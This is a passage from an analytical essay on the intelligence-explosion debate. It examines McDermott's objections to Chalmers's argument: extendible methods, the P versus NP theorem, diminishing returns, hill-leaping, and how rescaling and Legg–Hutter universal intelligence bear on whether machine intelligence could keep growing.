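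The doubt about hardware is more serious for the argument from obsolete products. According to Awret, McDermott held that there is no guarantee that people can keep extending hardware, because design breakthroughs are discontinuous and unpredictable. There is no "smooth manifold", meaning no continuous path of small improvements for engineers to follow. If so, a long run of better computers is a series of separate discoveries that could end with any one of them. Chalmers can reply that he never relied on hardware trends. He thinks the main bottleneck to AI is finding the right algorithms. But breakthroughs in algorithms may be just as discontinuous, and the claim that "small finite extendibility is enough" is no reason to expect the next one.

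McDermott may not have denied the extension premise itself. Chalmers says that McDermott allows for hundreds of AI+ systems, and argues that something close to an explosion would therefore follow even on McDermott's assumptions. If this is right, Awret and Chalmers can both be partly correct about which premise he was attacking, because someone can accept that there may be AI+ and still think Chalmers gave a poor argument for expecting it.

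Chalmers's reply establishes how much extension he needs, which is less than McDermott thought, but it does not identify a method that extends that far. His evidence for step 1 is still the general record of improvable programs and algorithms, and the thought that it would be odd for a method to stop at the human level.

### Where later methods come from

Chalmers is right that his argument for the amplification premise doesn't rely on extendibility. He derives the premise from claim (c), that a significantly more intelligent system can create a significantly more intelligent successor, and claim (c) doesn't specify a method. But a machine needs some method to build its successor, so the claim holds only if a suitable one is available.

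Suppose people score 100 and have a method that can produce systems scoring at most 130. With a δ of 10 points, they can use it to build AI1 at 110, which can use it to build AI2 at 120, which can use it to build AI3 at 130. AI3 then has to find a new method, because the old one cannot produce anything better than AI3. If the new method extends to 160, the chain can continue for three more generations. An intelligence explosion is therefore compatible with McDermott's view that every method has a limit, but it requires the machines to find a new method each time they reach the limit of the current one.

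Chalmers expects greater intelligence to supply the new methods. This is reasonable as far as it goes, since a more intelligent researcher will often see possibilities that others miss. People have also come up with several approaches to AI without becoming much more intelligent, so it would be odd if smarter machines could not find new ones. But the argument needs more than the occasional new method. Each one has to raise the next machine's intelligence by at least δ, which is the proportionality thesis again. Chalmers is right that the amplification premise doesn't need unlimited extendibility, but that is because he assumes that the designers' growing intelligence will provide the continued improvement that an extendible method would.

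Chalmers describes the two kinds of progress as hill-climbing and hill-leaping. In this metaphor, every possible intelligent system is a point on a landscape, and height stands for intelligence. Someone who keeps making small improvements to an existing system is climbing the nearest hill, and has to stop at the top even if there are higher hills elsewhere. Someone who designs quite a different kind of system can leap to another hill. Chalmers counts ordinary extendibility as a form of hill-climbing. He argues that hill-leaping can get much further, and complains that McDermott did not address this.

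On this picture, McDermott and Chalmers are closer than their exchange suggests. McDermott said that hardware progresses through discontinuous breakthroughs, which are leaps, and he doubted that progress will continue because nobody can predict a leap. Chalmers is optimistic because a leap lets a designer leave a hill after reaching its top. Which of them is right depends on whether, and by how much, more intelligent designers are more reliable at finding higher hills. A machine 10% more intelligent than its maker may do hardly any better if designers search almost blindly, but that small advantage might take it a long way if they can work out where the high ground is before they leap.

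### Complexity theory: P, NP and NP-complete problems

McDermott had no room in his symposium article for another argument, so he put it in a separate note. There he claimed, in *Theorem (informal statement)*, that no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense exist unless P = NP (McDermott 2012). This argument is about what a machine can compute in a reasonable time, whereas Bringsjord's objection was about what a machine can compute at all.

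P and NP are classes of problems in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. Route planning is a standard example. A driver has to visit a number of cities and return home, and wants the shortest possible round trip. The obvious way to find it is to work out the length of every possible trip. If the distance between two cities is the same in both directions, there are (n − 1)!/2 possible trips through n cities, where the exclamation mark means that (n − 1) is multiplied by every smaller whole number down to 1. For a computer that checks a billion trips a second, the time grows as follows:

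| Cities | Possible round trips | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 15 | About 44 billion | About 44 seconds |
| 20 | About 61 million billion | About two years |
| 25 | About 310,000 billion billion | About 10 million years |

There are cleverer ways to find the shortest trip, but nobody knows a method whose running time avoids very steep growth in the worst case. Suppose a better algorithm's running time only doubles with each extra city. A computer 1,000 times faster can then handle only about ten more cities in the same time, because doubling ten times multiplies the running time by 1,024.

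Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient in principle if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. With an n³ algorithm, doubling the number of cities multiplies the running time by eight, which is a large increase but far less steep than the growth in the table.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time. For example, NP includes the problem of whether there is a round trip through a set of cities that is shorter than a given length. Finding such a trip may be very hard, but a computer can check a proposed trip by adding up the distances and confirming that it visits every city.

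Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve a problem quickly can check an answer by solving the problem itself. If P = NP, then whenever computers can check answers in polynomial time, they can also find them in polynomial time. Most computer scientists think that P and NP are different, but the question is still open.

A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. The yes-or-no version of route planning is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for it, combined with these translations, would solve every other problem in NP in polynomial time, so P would equal NP.

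### McDermott's theorem

Muehlhauser and Salamon summarise McDermott's formal definition of an extendible method. Each step of improvement must produce a program that can solve, in polynomial time, all the solvable problems up to a certain size in an NP-complete class, and that size must grow polynomially with the number of steps. With this definition, the proof can be reconstructed in a few lines.

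Suppose the method produces a series of programs, where program k handles every route-planning question up to size k. "Easily improved" presumably means that each improvement also takes at most polynomial time. To find out whether a problem of size 300 has a round trip under 5,000 kilometres, someone can run the method for 300 steps and give the question to program 300. The program finds a short enough trip within its time limit if one exists, so if the time runs out, the answer is no.

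The total time is the time for 300 improvements plus one run of the final program. For a problem of size n, it is the time for n improvements plus one run, which is polynomial if each improvement and the final run take polynomial time. The method would then solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. Therefore, if P and NP are different, no such method exists.

The same polynomial time limit, such as n³, has to apply to every program in the series. If each program could have its own limit, the requirement would be trivial, because there are only finitely many questions up to any given size and a program could in principle look up all the answers in a stored table. The theorem would then fail.

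On this reconstruction, the theorem looks sound, and the definition is the argument's weak point. Muehlhauser and Salamon agree with McDermott that P and NP are probably different, but they deny that this makes an intelligence explosion less plausible. They say an explosion requires only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Humans cannot solve every large route-planning problem exactly in polynomial time either. Einstein was more intelligent than the average person, but nobody thinks this was because he could solve larger NP-complete problems in the worst case.

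Muehlhauser wrote in a forum comment that he had sent this reply to McDermott and that McDermott said he agreed with it. This is only Muehlhauser's account of a private exchange, but the reply doesn't depend on it.

The theorem would not help McDermott much even if solving NP-complete problems were the right measure of intelligence. Whether P equals NP depends on how solving time grows as problems grow without limit. Even if P and NP differ, a program could solve every route-planning problem of up to a million cities in a second, though it could not keep to the same polynomial limit for all larger problems. A method could therefore yield 49 or 100 successively better programs and then stall without contradicting the theorem. Chalmers needs only a finite extension to reach AI+ and a finite number of generations to reach AI++. As in the symposium, McDermott has shown at most that extension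 cannot go on for ever.

### What complexity limits in practice

The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives several reasons why the fact that so many important problems are this hard need not prevent machines from becoming much better at them than people are. The most important is that complexity results of this kind usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases, which practical work seldom requires.

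Route planning illustrates the difference. Checking every possible route becomes hopeless at about 25 cities, yet researchers have found exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities without needing an algorithm that would work as well on every possible set of cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they had found a route by 2007 that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.

Sorting is a simpler example. Merge sort and Quicksort are both algorithms for putting a list in order. Merge sort's worst-case running time grows more slowly, but Quicksort's worst case is uncommon, and Quicksort is usually faster. A programmer who considered only the worst case would often choose the slower algorithm. People can also avoid some hard problems altogether. A warehouse robot may be worse than a human worker at finding its way around, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor so that the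 robot can always determine its location.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argues that if P and NP are different, this limits all classical digital computation and may well limit human brains too. Machines could surpass people without solving arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time, by using rules of thumb that are imperfect but better than the ones evolution gave us. Aaronson adds that a proof that P = NP might speed up the rise of such machines but would not guarantee it. This fits McDermott's theorem, which says that P = NP is necessary for an extendible method in his sense, but not that it is sufficient.

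The technologist Nathan Myhrvold has argued that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who can work on them need not fear for their jobs. The essay replies that even if a problem will always be hard for computers, people may not always be better at it. Chess and Go are computationally difficult in this way, and computers already play both better than people do.

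These examples remove the supposed barrier, but they do not show that more intelligence would always produce much better results. If a program already plans a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, a far more intelligent program can shorten the trip by no more than that. More intelligence is useful only where present solutions are well short of the best ones, and complexity theory does not establish how many such tasks there are. Designing intelligent systems is presumably one of them, since nobody has suggested that current designs are within a fraction of a percent of the best.

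McDermott's theorem therefore does not settle the original question about extendible methods. When Muehlhauser posted his reply, another commenter objected that McDermott had also faulted Chalmers for not showing that existing methods are extendible enough. Muehlhauser conceded that he and Salamon had not rebutted everything in McDermott's article, but said that Chalmers's own reply was adequate. On this point, however, Chalmers had said only that a small extension would be enough, without showing that any method for building a human-level AI could also build one more intelligent than every human.

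## Shrinking steps and diminishing returns

Even if machines always find a new method when an old one reaches its limit, each new method may add less than the one before. McDermott raised this mathematical problem in the symposium. Chalmers quotes him as saying that the argument for the amplification premise is unsound because a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit".

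Such a series has a limit. Suppose people score 100, the first AI+ scores 110, and each later gain is half the one before. The next three machines score 115, 117.5 and 118.75. Every machine is more intelligent than its maker and the series never ends, but no machine in it reaches 120.

### What the minimum step achieves

Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the minimum gain of δ, which is part of the definitions that precede the argument. In the example, δ is 10 points. The machine that scores 115 is better than its maker, but it isn't an AI2, because an AI2 must score at least 120. Chalmers's chain therefore ends after one machine, even though the improvements continue forever.

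This reply shows that the argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not they are true. If Chalmers had assumed only that every machine can build a better one, his argument would have been invalid, because that assumption holds in a shrinking series that never reaches AI++. Since he requires a gain of δ, a shrinking series instead makes one of his premises false, namely that every AI(n) will create an AI(n+1) unless a defeater stops it.

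But a definition does not make a better machine easier to build. It changes the question from whether endless improvements add up to AI++ to whether a machine that scores 110 can build one that scores 120. Chalmers accepts that someone could doubt this, but says that McDermott's formal point gives no reason to. Chalmers is right, since the possibility of a shrinking series is not evidence that machine intelligence would follow one. Still, McDermott called the argument "unsound", and a valid argument is unsound if it has a false premise, so he could have defended his conclusion without the mathematics if he had evidence that the gains would shrink.

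### Which shrinking series have a ceiling

In 2010, Chalmers had given his own example of diminishing returns, in which a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. A starting score of 100 rises to 110, 115.5, 118.4, 119.9 and 120.6, and levels off at about 121.4. The total gain is about 21%, slightly more than the 20% the increases add up to, because each one applies to a higher score than the last.

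Walsh describes a similar pattern in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He argues that a system might improve itself infinitely many times and still have bounded intelligence. If each generation improves by only half the last change, he says, the system will never get beyond doubling its intelligence. That limit depends on the size of the first gain. Gains that halve each time add up to twice the first gain, so the system approaches double its original intelligence if the first gain is 50%, and triple if it is 100%.

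How quickly the gains shrink matters even more. If people score 100 and the first gain is 10 points, the ceilings are:

| Each gain as a share of the one before | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 50% | 120 |
| 90% | 200 |
| 99% | 1,100 |
| 99.9% | 10,100 |

In the last row, the gains shrink exponentially, as McDermott described, but the machines still reach 100 times the human score after 4,603 generations. So a limit prevents AI++ only if it is below the AI++ level, although reaching that level may take too long to count as Chalmers's "soon after".

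Gains can also keep shrinking while their total grows without limit. Suppose the first gain is 10 points, the second 10/2, the third 10/3, the fourth 10/4, and so on. The total is 10 times the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which mathematicians call the harmonic series. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on without end, so the sum eventually exceeds any number.

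Diminishing gains therefore don't imply a ceiling. But each group is twice as long as the one before, so the total grows extremely slowly. It takes 12,367 terms to pass 10, so the machines would need 12,367 generations to gain 100 points and double the human score. To reach 100 times the human score, they would need a 430-digit number of generations. Even without a ceiling, growth this slow would not support Chalmers's expectation of AI++ within decades of AI+.

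*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) describes a less extreme case, using a model of Bostrom's. A system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance. If both increase linearly with intelligence, a much more intelligent system puts much more effort into improving itself but also meets much more resistance, so its growth rate approaches a constant from below.

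Intelligence would then rise by nearly the same number of points every year, with no ceiling and no explosion. If every generation took a year, no gain would be smaller than the first, so the gains would satisfy the proportionality thesis if δ is a difference but not if it is a ratio. *Don't Fear the Reaper* shows what would happen if resistance rose in that way, but does not present this as a decisive argument against an explosion. Bostrom had not considered that resistance might rise at all.

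### How close to proportionate the gains must be

A simple model can show how much diminishing returns would matter. It is only an illustration and does not come from Chalmers or his critics. Let G be a system's intelligence, with people at 1, and suppose that the best successor the system can build scores

1.1 × G^p.

The design exponent p measures how strongly the intelligence of the best successor depends on the designer's. People have a G of 1, so whatever p is, they can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If p is 1, doubling the designer's intelligence doubles that of the best successor it can build, which is strict proportion. If p is 0, the designer's intelligence makes no difference, and no designer can build a machine with a G above 1.1.

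An exponent of 0.5 could arise if the work needed to design a system rises with the square of the system's intelligence, and a designer can do work in proportion to its own intelligence. A designer four times as intelligent as another could then do four times the work, but its best successor would be only twice as intelligent as the other's.

The first machine in the chain scores 1.1, the second 1.1^(1+p), the third 1.1^(1+p+p²), and so on. If p is less than 1, the sum 1 + p + p² + … approaches 1/(1−p), so the ceiling is 1.1^(1/(1−p)). The second column of the table gives the lead of one designer's best successor over another's when the first designer is 10% more intelligent than the second.

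| p | Lead passed on from a 10% lead | Ceiling (people = 1) | Generations to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 1.21 | Never |
| 0.9 | 9.0% | 2.6 | Never |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 6.7 | Never |
| 0.98 | 9.8% | 117 | 168 |
| 0.99 | 9.9% | About 13,800 | 66 |
| 1 | 10% | None | 49 |
| 1.1 | 11.1% | None | 19 |

An exponent of 0.5 gives successive gains of 10%, 4.9% and 2.4%, almost exactly as in Chalmers's example. But returns can diminish much more slowly and still prevent an explosion. With an exponent of 0.9, each gain is about nine-tenths of the one before, and the chain stops at 2.6 times the human score. The ceiling reaches 100 times the human score only when the exponent is about 0.98. Raising the exponent from 1 to 1.1 cuts the number of generations needed to reach that level from 49 to 19.

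These results depend heavily on the first gain. If people could build a machine twice as intelligent as themselves, the ceiling at p = 0.9 would be 1,024 instead of 2.6, and an exponent of about 0.85 would be enough to reach 100. The model also keeps the factor fixed at 1.1, but later designers would inherit the knowledge and tools of earlier ones, so even a designer no more intelligent than its maker might build something better. That would raise both the factor and the ceiling.

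A ceiling in this model limits what this chain of designers can reach, though more intelligent systems may be possible. An explosion might level off far below the limits of intelligence, for example because the system becomes so large and complex that it is hard to improve, and different explosions might end at different levels. Ord warns that people sometimes tacitly assume an explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and so picture its products as omniscient or perfectly rational.

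Diminishing returns to research also don't necessarily mean that each generation gains less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls such returns the obstacle that a software-driven explosion has to overcome, because researchers can find each idea only once. But a commenter on *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Thorstad's paper, points out that progress can still accelerate if the research output of AI systems grows faster than the difficulty of improving them. Suppose each doubling of intelligence takes twice as much research as the last, but also makes the systems four times as productive. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. Whether research output does grow faster than the difficulty has to be measured.

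### Turing and the promise of breakthroughs

Chalmers complained that McDermott had not addressed the discussion of diminishing returns in Chalmers's 2010 article, which already covered the worry about convergence. The complaint is fair, since McDermott was commenting on that article. But the discussion is only a couple of paragraphs long, so McDermott had little to address.

In it, Chalmers hopes for growing returns (p greater than 1 in the model above) because a 10% increase in intelligence would probably bring "all sorts of intellectual breakthroughs". Thorstad dismisses this argument as a restatement of the proportionality thesis. That is a little harsh, because the mention of breakthroughs suggests how a small advantage could have a large effect. A designer slightly too weak to solve a problem may get nothing from working on it, while a slightly stronger one gets the whole solution.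 If many valuable problems lie just beyond people's reach, a machine 10% more intelligent could solve a lot of them at once.

That might explain one large gain. For the chain to continue, each machine would have to find another set of equally valuable problems that had been just beyond its maker's ability. Chalmers gives no reason to expect that such a set will always exist.

He does offer as evidence a comparison between Turing and an average person. Thorstad objects that this example is about design capacity and that it is local, because it concerns one moment in the history of computing. Sceptics can accept that the thesis held at that moment while denying that it would keep holding through a long process of self-improvement. Thorstad adds that Turing worked when computing was very young, before researchers had made the easiest discoveries, so the example comes from the period when diminishing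 returns were least likely to show.

Suppose the first three generations bring gains of 10%, 15% and 20%, and later ones bring 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. The first three gains alone would suggest increasing returns, but the series levels off about 84% above its start. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher who discussed the singularity sympathetically in the symposium, expects something like this. *The Singularity May Be Near* quotes his view that a self-improving system would make significant gains at first, by finding the "low-hanging fruit", and that later improvements would be rarer and smaller. He compares the pattern to a bell curve.

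Thorstad gives a real example of growth that did not last. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed instead.

In the comments on *Summary*, someone asks why the growth has to be sustained, since a few days of explosive growth might be enough. One reply is that growth which soon slows down would be impressive but not a break in history. Chalmers's argument depends on the number of generations, not the number of days. Forty-nine gains of 10% would be enough even if they all came in one weekend, while ten would leave the machines at 2.6 times the human score however fast they came. The Turing example is at best evidence about one generation.

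Thorstad's objection weakens this evidence but does not show that returns would diminish. He relies on studies of research productivity for that claim. Chalmers's fallback is that a large increase in speed could produce some of the effects of an explosion even if returns did diminish. That would make the thesis less important, but would not support it.

### Hill-climbing and hill-leaping

Chalmers's remaining defence addresses the risk that designers who improve a system by small steps will get stuck at a design that no small step improves, even though better designs exist. He thinks this is less likely than it sounds, because intelligence space has an enormous number of dimensions and therefore of paths. A designer is stuck only if none of those paths leads to an improvement. Suppose that each possible change independently has an even chance of improving the design. With 10 possible changes,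 the chance that none of them helps is 1 in 1,024. With 100, it is less than 1 in a million trillion trillion.

Real designs are less favourable than this. The effects of different changes are seldom independent, and a system that has already been improved many times is not a random point on the landscape, because earlier designers have made many of the changes that helped. More fundamentally, having many paths makes it likely that one leads up, but not that it leads up steeply. In the series with gains of 10%, 5% and 2.5%, there is always a path upward. The number of dimensions is therefore a good reply to the claim that improvement will stop, but not to McDermott's point that improvement can continue forever and still approach a limit.

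Hill-leaping is a better reply to him, since a leap can be large. In the worst case, designers cannot see at all where the higher hills are, so they try designs completely at random and keep the best one so far. The first design is a record by default, the second has a 1 in 2 chance of being the best so far, the third 1 in 3, and so on. The expected number of records is the harmonic series again, so a designer can expect about ten records in the first 12,367 attempts. Each further record requires the total number of attempts to grow about 2.7-fold.

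Intelligent designers would do much better than this, because theory lets them rule out most bad designs without building them. But better designs become rarer as the current one improves, so the designers' foresight has to improve quickly enough to compensate. Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* gives a reason to doubt that it would, quoting the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves on what they call the complexity brake. As scientists understand natural systems more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, which slows further progress. Walsh concludes that even exponential improvement in AI might not be enough if the problems AI has to solve become harder still. The complexity brake is a generalisation about human science, and it might have less effect on a machine that could master every specialism at once.

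Chalmers allows that climbing and leaping may never reach some areas of the landscape. He compares these areas to inaccessible cardinals in set theory, infinite numbers too large to reach by the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones. But he sees good reason to believe that the two processes can take us far beyond ordinary human capacities. This could be true even if the proportionality thesis were false. Two leaps that each multiplied intelligence by ten would take machines to 100 times the human level, whether or not a third leap was possible. The argument for AI++ would then rest on the size of a few particular discoveries rather than on mathematical induction.

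### Teaching and AI design

The parody that Chalmers heard at Berkeley applies Good's reasoning to training teachers. People have been teaching teachers for thousands of years without a "teaching explosion". If Good's reasoning fails for teaching, anyone defending it has to identify what makes it work for designing machines.

Chalmers doubts that a better teacher's advantage carries over to the pupils. He also suggests that the brain's limited capacity may make diminishing returns inevitable for extraordinary teachers. He says a defender of the thesis can argue that AI design differs from teaching in these respects, but he does not develop the argument.

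The clearest difference is that a teacher has to work with the brains pupils have, while a designer of machines can change the architecture itself. A limit in one design therefore need not apply to the next. A program can also copy itself completely and then try to improve the copy, whereas a teacher needs years to pass on part of what they know, and every new pupil starts from the beginning. Copying protects against losses between generations, but it doesn't supply the next gain of δ, since a perfect copy is exactly as intelligent as the original.

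Teaching and machine design are alike in that the result depends on several inputs. A pupil's skill depends on talent, effort and time as well as on the teacher's skill. Suppose that, with everything else fixed, a pupil's skill is proportional to the teacher's skill raised to the power of 0.3. A teacher who is 10% better than a colleague will then have pupils who are only 2.9% better. A machine's intelligence likewise depends on computing power, data and experimental results as well as on its designers' intelligence. If these other inputs stay fixed, the design exponent may also be well below 1.

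The other inputs need not stay fixed, however. A better teacher cannot give the next class larger brains, but a more intelligent machine might find ways to get more computing power or run more experiments for its successor. If these inputs grew along with the designers' intelligence, each generation might gain as much as the last, even though intelligence alone would not have been enough.

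## Upper limits and the choice of a measure of intelligence

Whether each generation of machines gains as much as the last depends partly on how people measure a gain. Chalmers admits that if his own argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

### The same machines on different scales

Suppose four machines, each built by the one before, score 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Each is ten times as intelligent as its maker, so the gains are proportionate. The base-10 logarithms of these scores are 2, 3, 4 and 5. On this scale every gain is one point, which is an increase of 50% for the second machine, 33% for the third and 25% for the fourth. The proportionality thesis now holds if δ is a difference, but not if it is a ratio. Taking logarithms a second time gives the same machines scores of about 0.30,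 0.48, 0.60 and 0.70, and the thesis fails on both readings.

Rescaling can also make the thesis hold. The scores 100, 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, where each gain is half the previous one, never reach 120. But if we replace each score by 20/(120 − score), the same machines score 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so their measured intelligence doubles every generation without limit. Any endless series of improvements can be rescaled this way, because we can assign the scores 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to its members in order.

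The threshold for AI++ also depends on the choice of measure, because Chalmers defines AI++ as a system that is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. If the mouse scores 1 and the human 100, AI++ would score 199 if we measure the distance as a difference, or 10,000 if we measure it as a ratio.

Chalmers responds by restricting the argument to measures that agree well enough with intuitive ones, so that its conclusion captures the intuitive claim that there will be AI far more intelligent than humans. The restriction is sensible and probably excludes 20/(120 − score). But people's intuitions about intelligence are much firmer about order than about amounts. Nearly everyone agrees that a person is more intelligent than a dog, but hardly anyone has a view on whether the person is five times or fifty times as intelligent. IQ scores don't help, because testers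 base them on a person's rank in the population. A score of 110 means that someone did better than about three-quarters of people, not that they are 10% more intelligent than someone who scored 100.

The formal version of the argument has the same weakness. There, a score G measures a capacity if a system with more of the capacity always has a higher G. Chalmers adds in brackets that one might also require degrees of G to correspond to degrees of the capacity "in some formal or intuitive sense". Without this requirement, a believer and a sceptic can each choose a G that gives the result they want for the same line of machines.

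Dennett raised a different objection in the symposium, that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so anthropocentric that it distorts what they are trying to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion on it would still matter, and that the argument may also work on a less anthropocentric measure. This is a fair answer to Dennett's concern about which abilities a measure covers, but it doesn't address rescaling. Even if two scales cover the same abilities, the same systems can show proportionate gains on one and shrinking gains on the other.

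Rescaling cannot change the order of the machines or what each can do. If the ninth machine in a series can design a working fusion reactor, it can do so whatever score we give it. Chalmers could therefore state his conclusion as a list of abilities and avoid the problem of scales. But he would then have trouble arguing for it, because his induction needs a gain of at least δ in every generation, which can only be measured on a scale.

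### Universal intelligence

Hutter essentially agreed with Chalmers, but wanted to clarify what it would mean for intelligence to explode. He distinguishes numerical intelligence, which is a score such as IQ, from real intelligence, which is what people would intuitively regard as intelligence. He also distinguishes an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise far beyond the human level, from an intelligence singularity, in which intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. A score can rise to infinity without a comparable rise in real intelligence, so he needed a measure he could trust. Hutter seems to have been content with the definition of universal intelligence he already had, although Awret says he thought the idea of an explosion required a better one.

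That definition comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter informally define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes this as one of the definitions closest to consensus among researchers.

Legg and Hutter model intelligence using an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, but environments reward different things, so this one goal can represent any task, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins, and the player wins both if it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess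 one head. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes its guess.

An agent that does well in only one environment is not very intelligent in this sense. Legg and Hutter point out that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas the chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Their measure therefore includes every environment whose behaviour a computer program could generate, even if the behaviour is partly random. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. If a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer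 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

The universal intelligence of an agent π, written Υ (upsilon), is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 20-bit program counts about a thousandth as much as one with a 10-bit program.

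V also depends on a choice about how to weigh early rewards against late ones. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with one that averages 0.2 while it explores for 80 rounds and then earns 1.0 in every round. The first agent is ahead after 100 rounds, with 90 to the second's 36, but behind after 1,000, with 900 to 936. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a time limit by admitting only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so that each environment determines how much early and late rewards count.

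The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across them. AIXI is incomputable, so no computer can run it. Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that Υ is only a theoretical definition and does not suit direct tests of real agents.

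Every agent's Υ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain this with two computable environments: heaven, which always gives a reward of 1, and hell, which always gives 0. Every agent does well in heaven and badly in hell, so none can score exactly 0 or 1 overall. Intelligence therefore has an upper limit on this measure, and Hutter says that, at face value, this would make an intelligence explosion impossible.

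### Tic-tac-toe, chess and the real world

To show how intelligence could have a limit, Hutter imagines a world that contains only games of tic-tac-toe. Everyone in it wants to win, or at least not to lose. Several strategies never lose, and programs can easily learn them by playing against themselves. Once a player has one, it cannot become more intelligent in that world, and thinking a million times faster would not improve its play.

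In a world of chess, perfect play is again possible in theory, by working through every possible continuation to the end of the game, but the calculation is far too long for any real computer. (Hutter thinks there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.) Chess players can therefore keep improving indefinitely, approaching a limit they never reach.

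Hutter then shows that changing the scale can remove the upper limit. Suppose perfect play has an intelligence I of 1, and the best program at each time t before 1 has an intelligence of t. Intelligence then rises steadily to 1 and stops. If we measure it by 1/(1 − I) instead, the best program scores 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 1,000 at time 0.999, and the score becomes infinite at time 1. This is a mathematical singularity, but Hutter doubts that it reflects a real explosion, because a program with an intelligence of t + 0.001 is only a tiny bit better than one with an intelligence of t. On the original scale, perfect play is 1,000 times as intelligent as a program that scores 0.001, which he finds more plausible than its being infinitely more intelligent.

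He is surely right that nobody should infer an explosion from a change of scale. But it is less clear that the bounded scale is the natural one, even for chess. Chess players rate each other on the Elo scale, which has no built-in maximum and on which a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Suppose successive programs take 90%, 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% of the points in games against the same opponent:

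| Share of points (I) | Elo lead over the opponent | 1/(1 − I) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 382 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 798 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 1,600 | 10,000 |

The gains shrink in the first column, stay close to 400 points in the second, and are tenfold in the third. The third column gives the number of points at stake for every point the program drops. That number matters to someone betting that the program will never drop a point, even if it may look contrived. A scale can therefore be reasonable for one purpose and misleading for another, and the word "intelligence" doesn't specify the purpose.

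Hutter sees this difficulty with Υ: because its numerical value can rise only to a limit, the increase in real intelligence may also be limited, in which case there would be no explosion. But he adds that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead in Υ might decide which agents survive or hold power. He compares this to sports in which a split second decides the winner, and admits that the analogy is weak. If the analogy holds, Chalmers could base his argument on power over the world instead of Υ, since his formal version allows other capacities, but he would have to show that this capacity amplifies itself. Hutter also suggests that the real world is vastly richer than chess, so its intelligence scale may have no limit, though he thinks such arguments are hard to make rigorous.

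### How soon a limit would stop the chain

A maximum of 1 refutes the unrestricted proportionality thesis, because no fixed gain can repeat forever below a ceiling. How much this matters depends on where people are on the scale. If people score 0.1, then 24 gains of 10% bring the machines to 0.985, and a 25th would take them to 1.08, above the maximum. If people score 0.01, the gains can continue for longer, but the total rise is still less than 100-fold. The last column of the table assumes that each gain is the same number of points as the first, as the difference reading requires.

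| Human score | Largest possible rise | Generation by which 10% gains must fail | Generation by which equal gains must fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Less than 2-fold | 8th | 10th |
| 0.1 | Less than 10-fold | 25th | 90th |
| 0.01 | Less than 100-fold | 49th | 990th |
| 0.001 | Less than 1,000-fold | 73rd | 9,990th |

These are the latest points at which the gains could fail. They might well shrink sooner.

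Chalmers could answer that his argument doesn't need the thesis to hold forever. If people score 0.001 and superintelligence requires a 100-fold rise, 49 successive gains of 10% would be enough, and the machines would still score only about 0.11. A limit on Υ threatens his conclusion only if people are already fairly high on the scale. In his reply, however, Chalmers does not address Hutter's bound. He says he has little to add to Hutter's analysis of the character of an explosion, and mostly discusses whether people inside or outside one would notice it.

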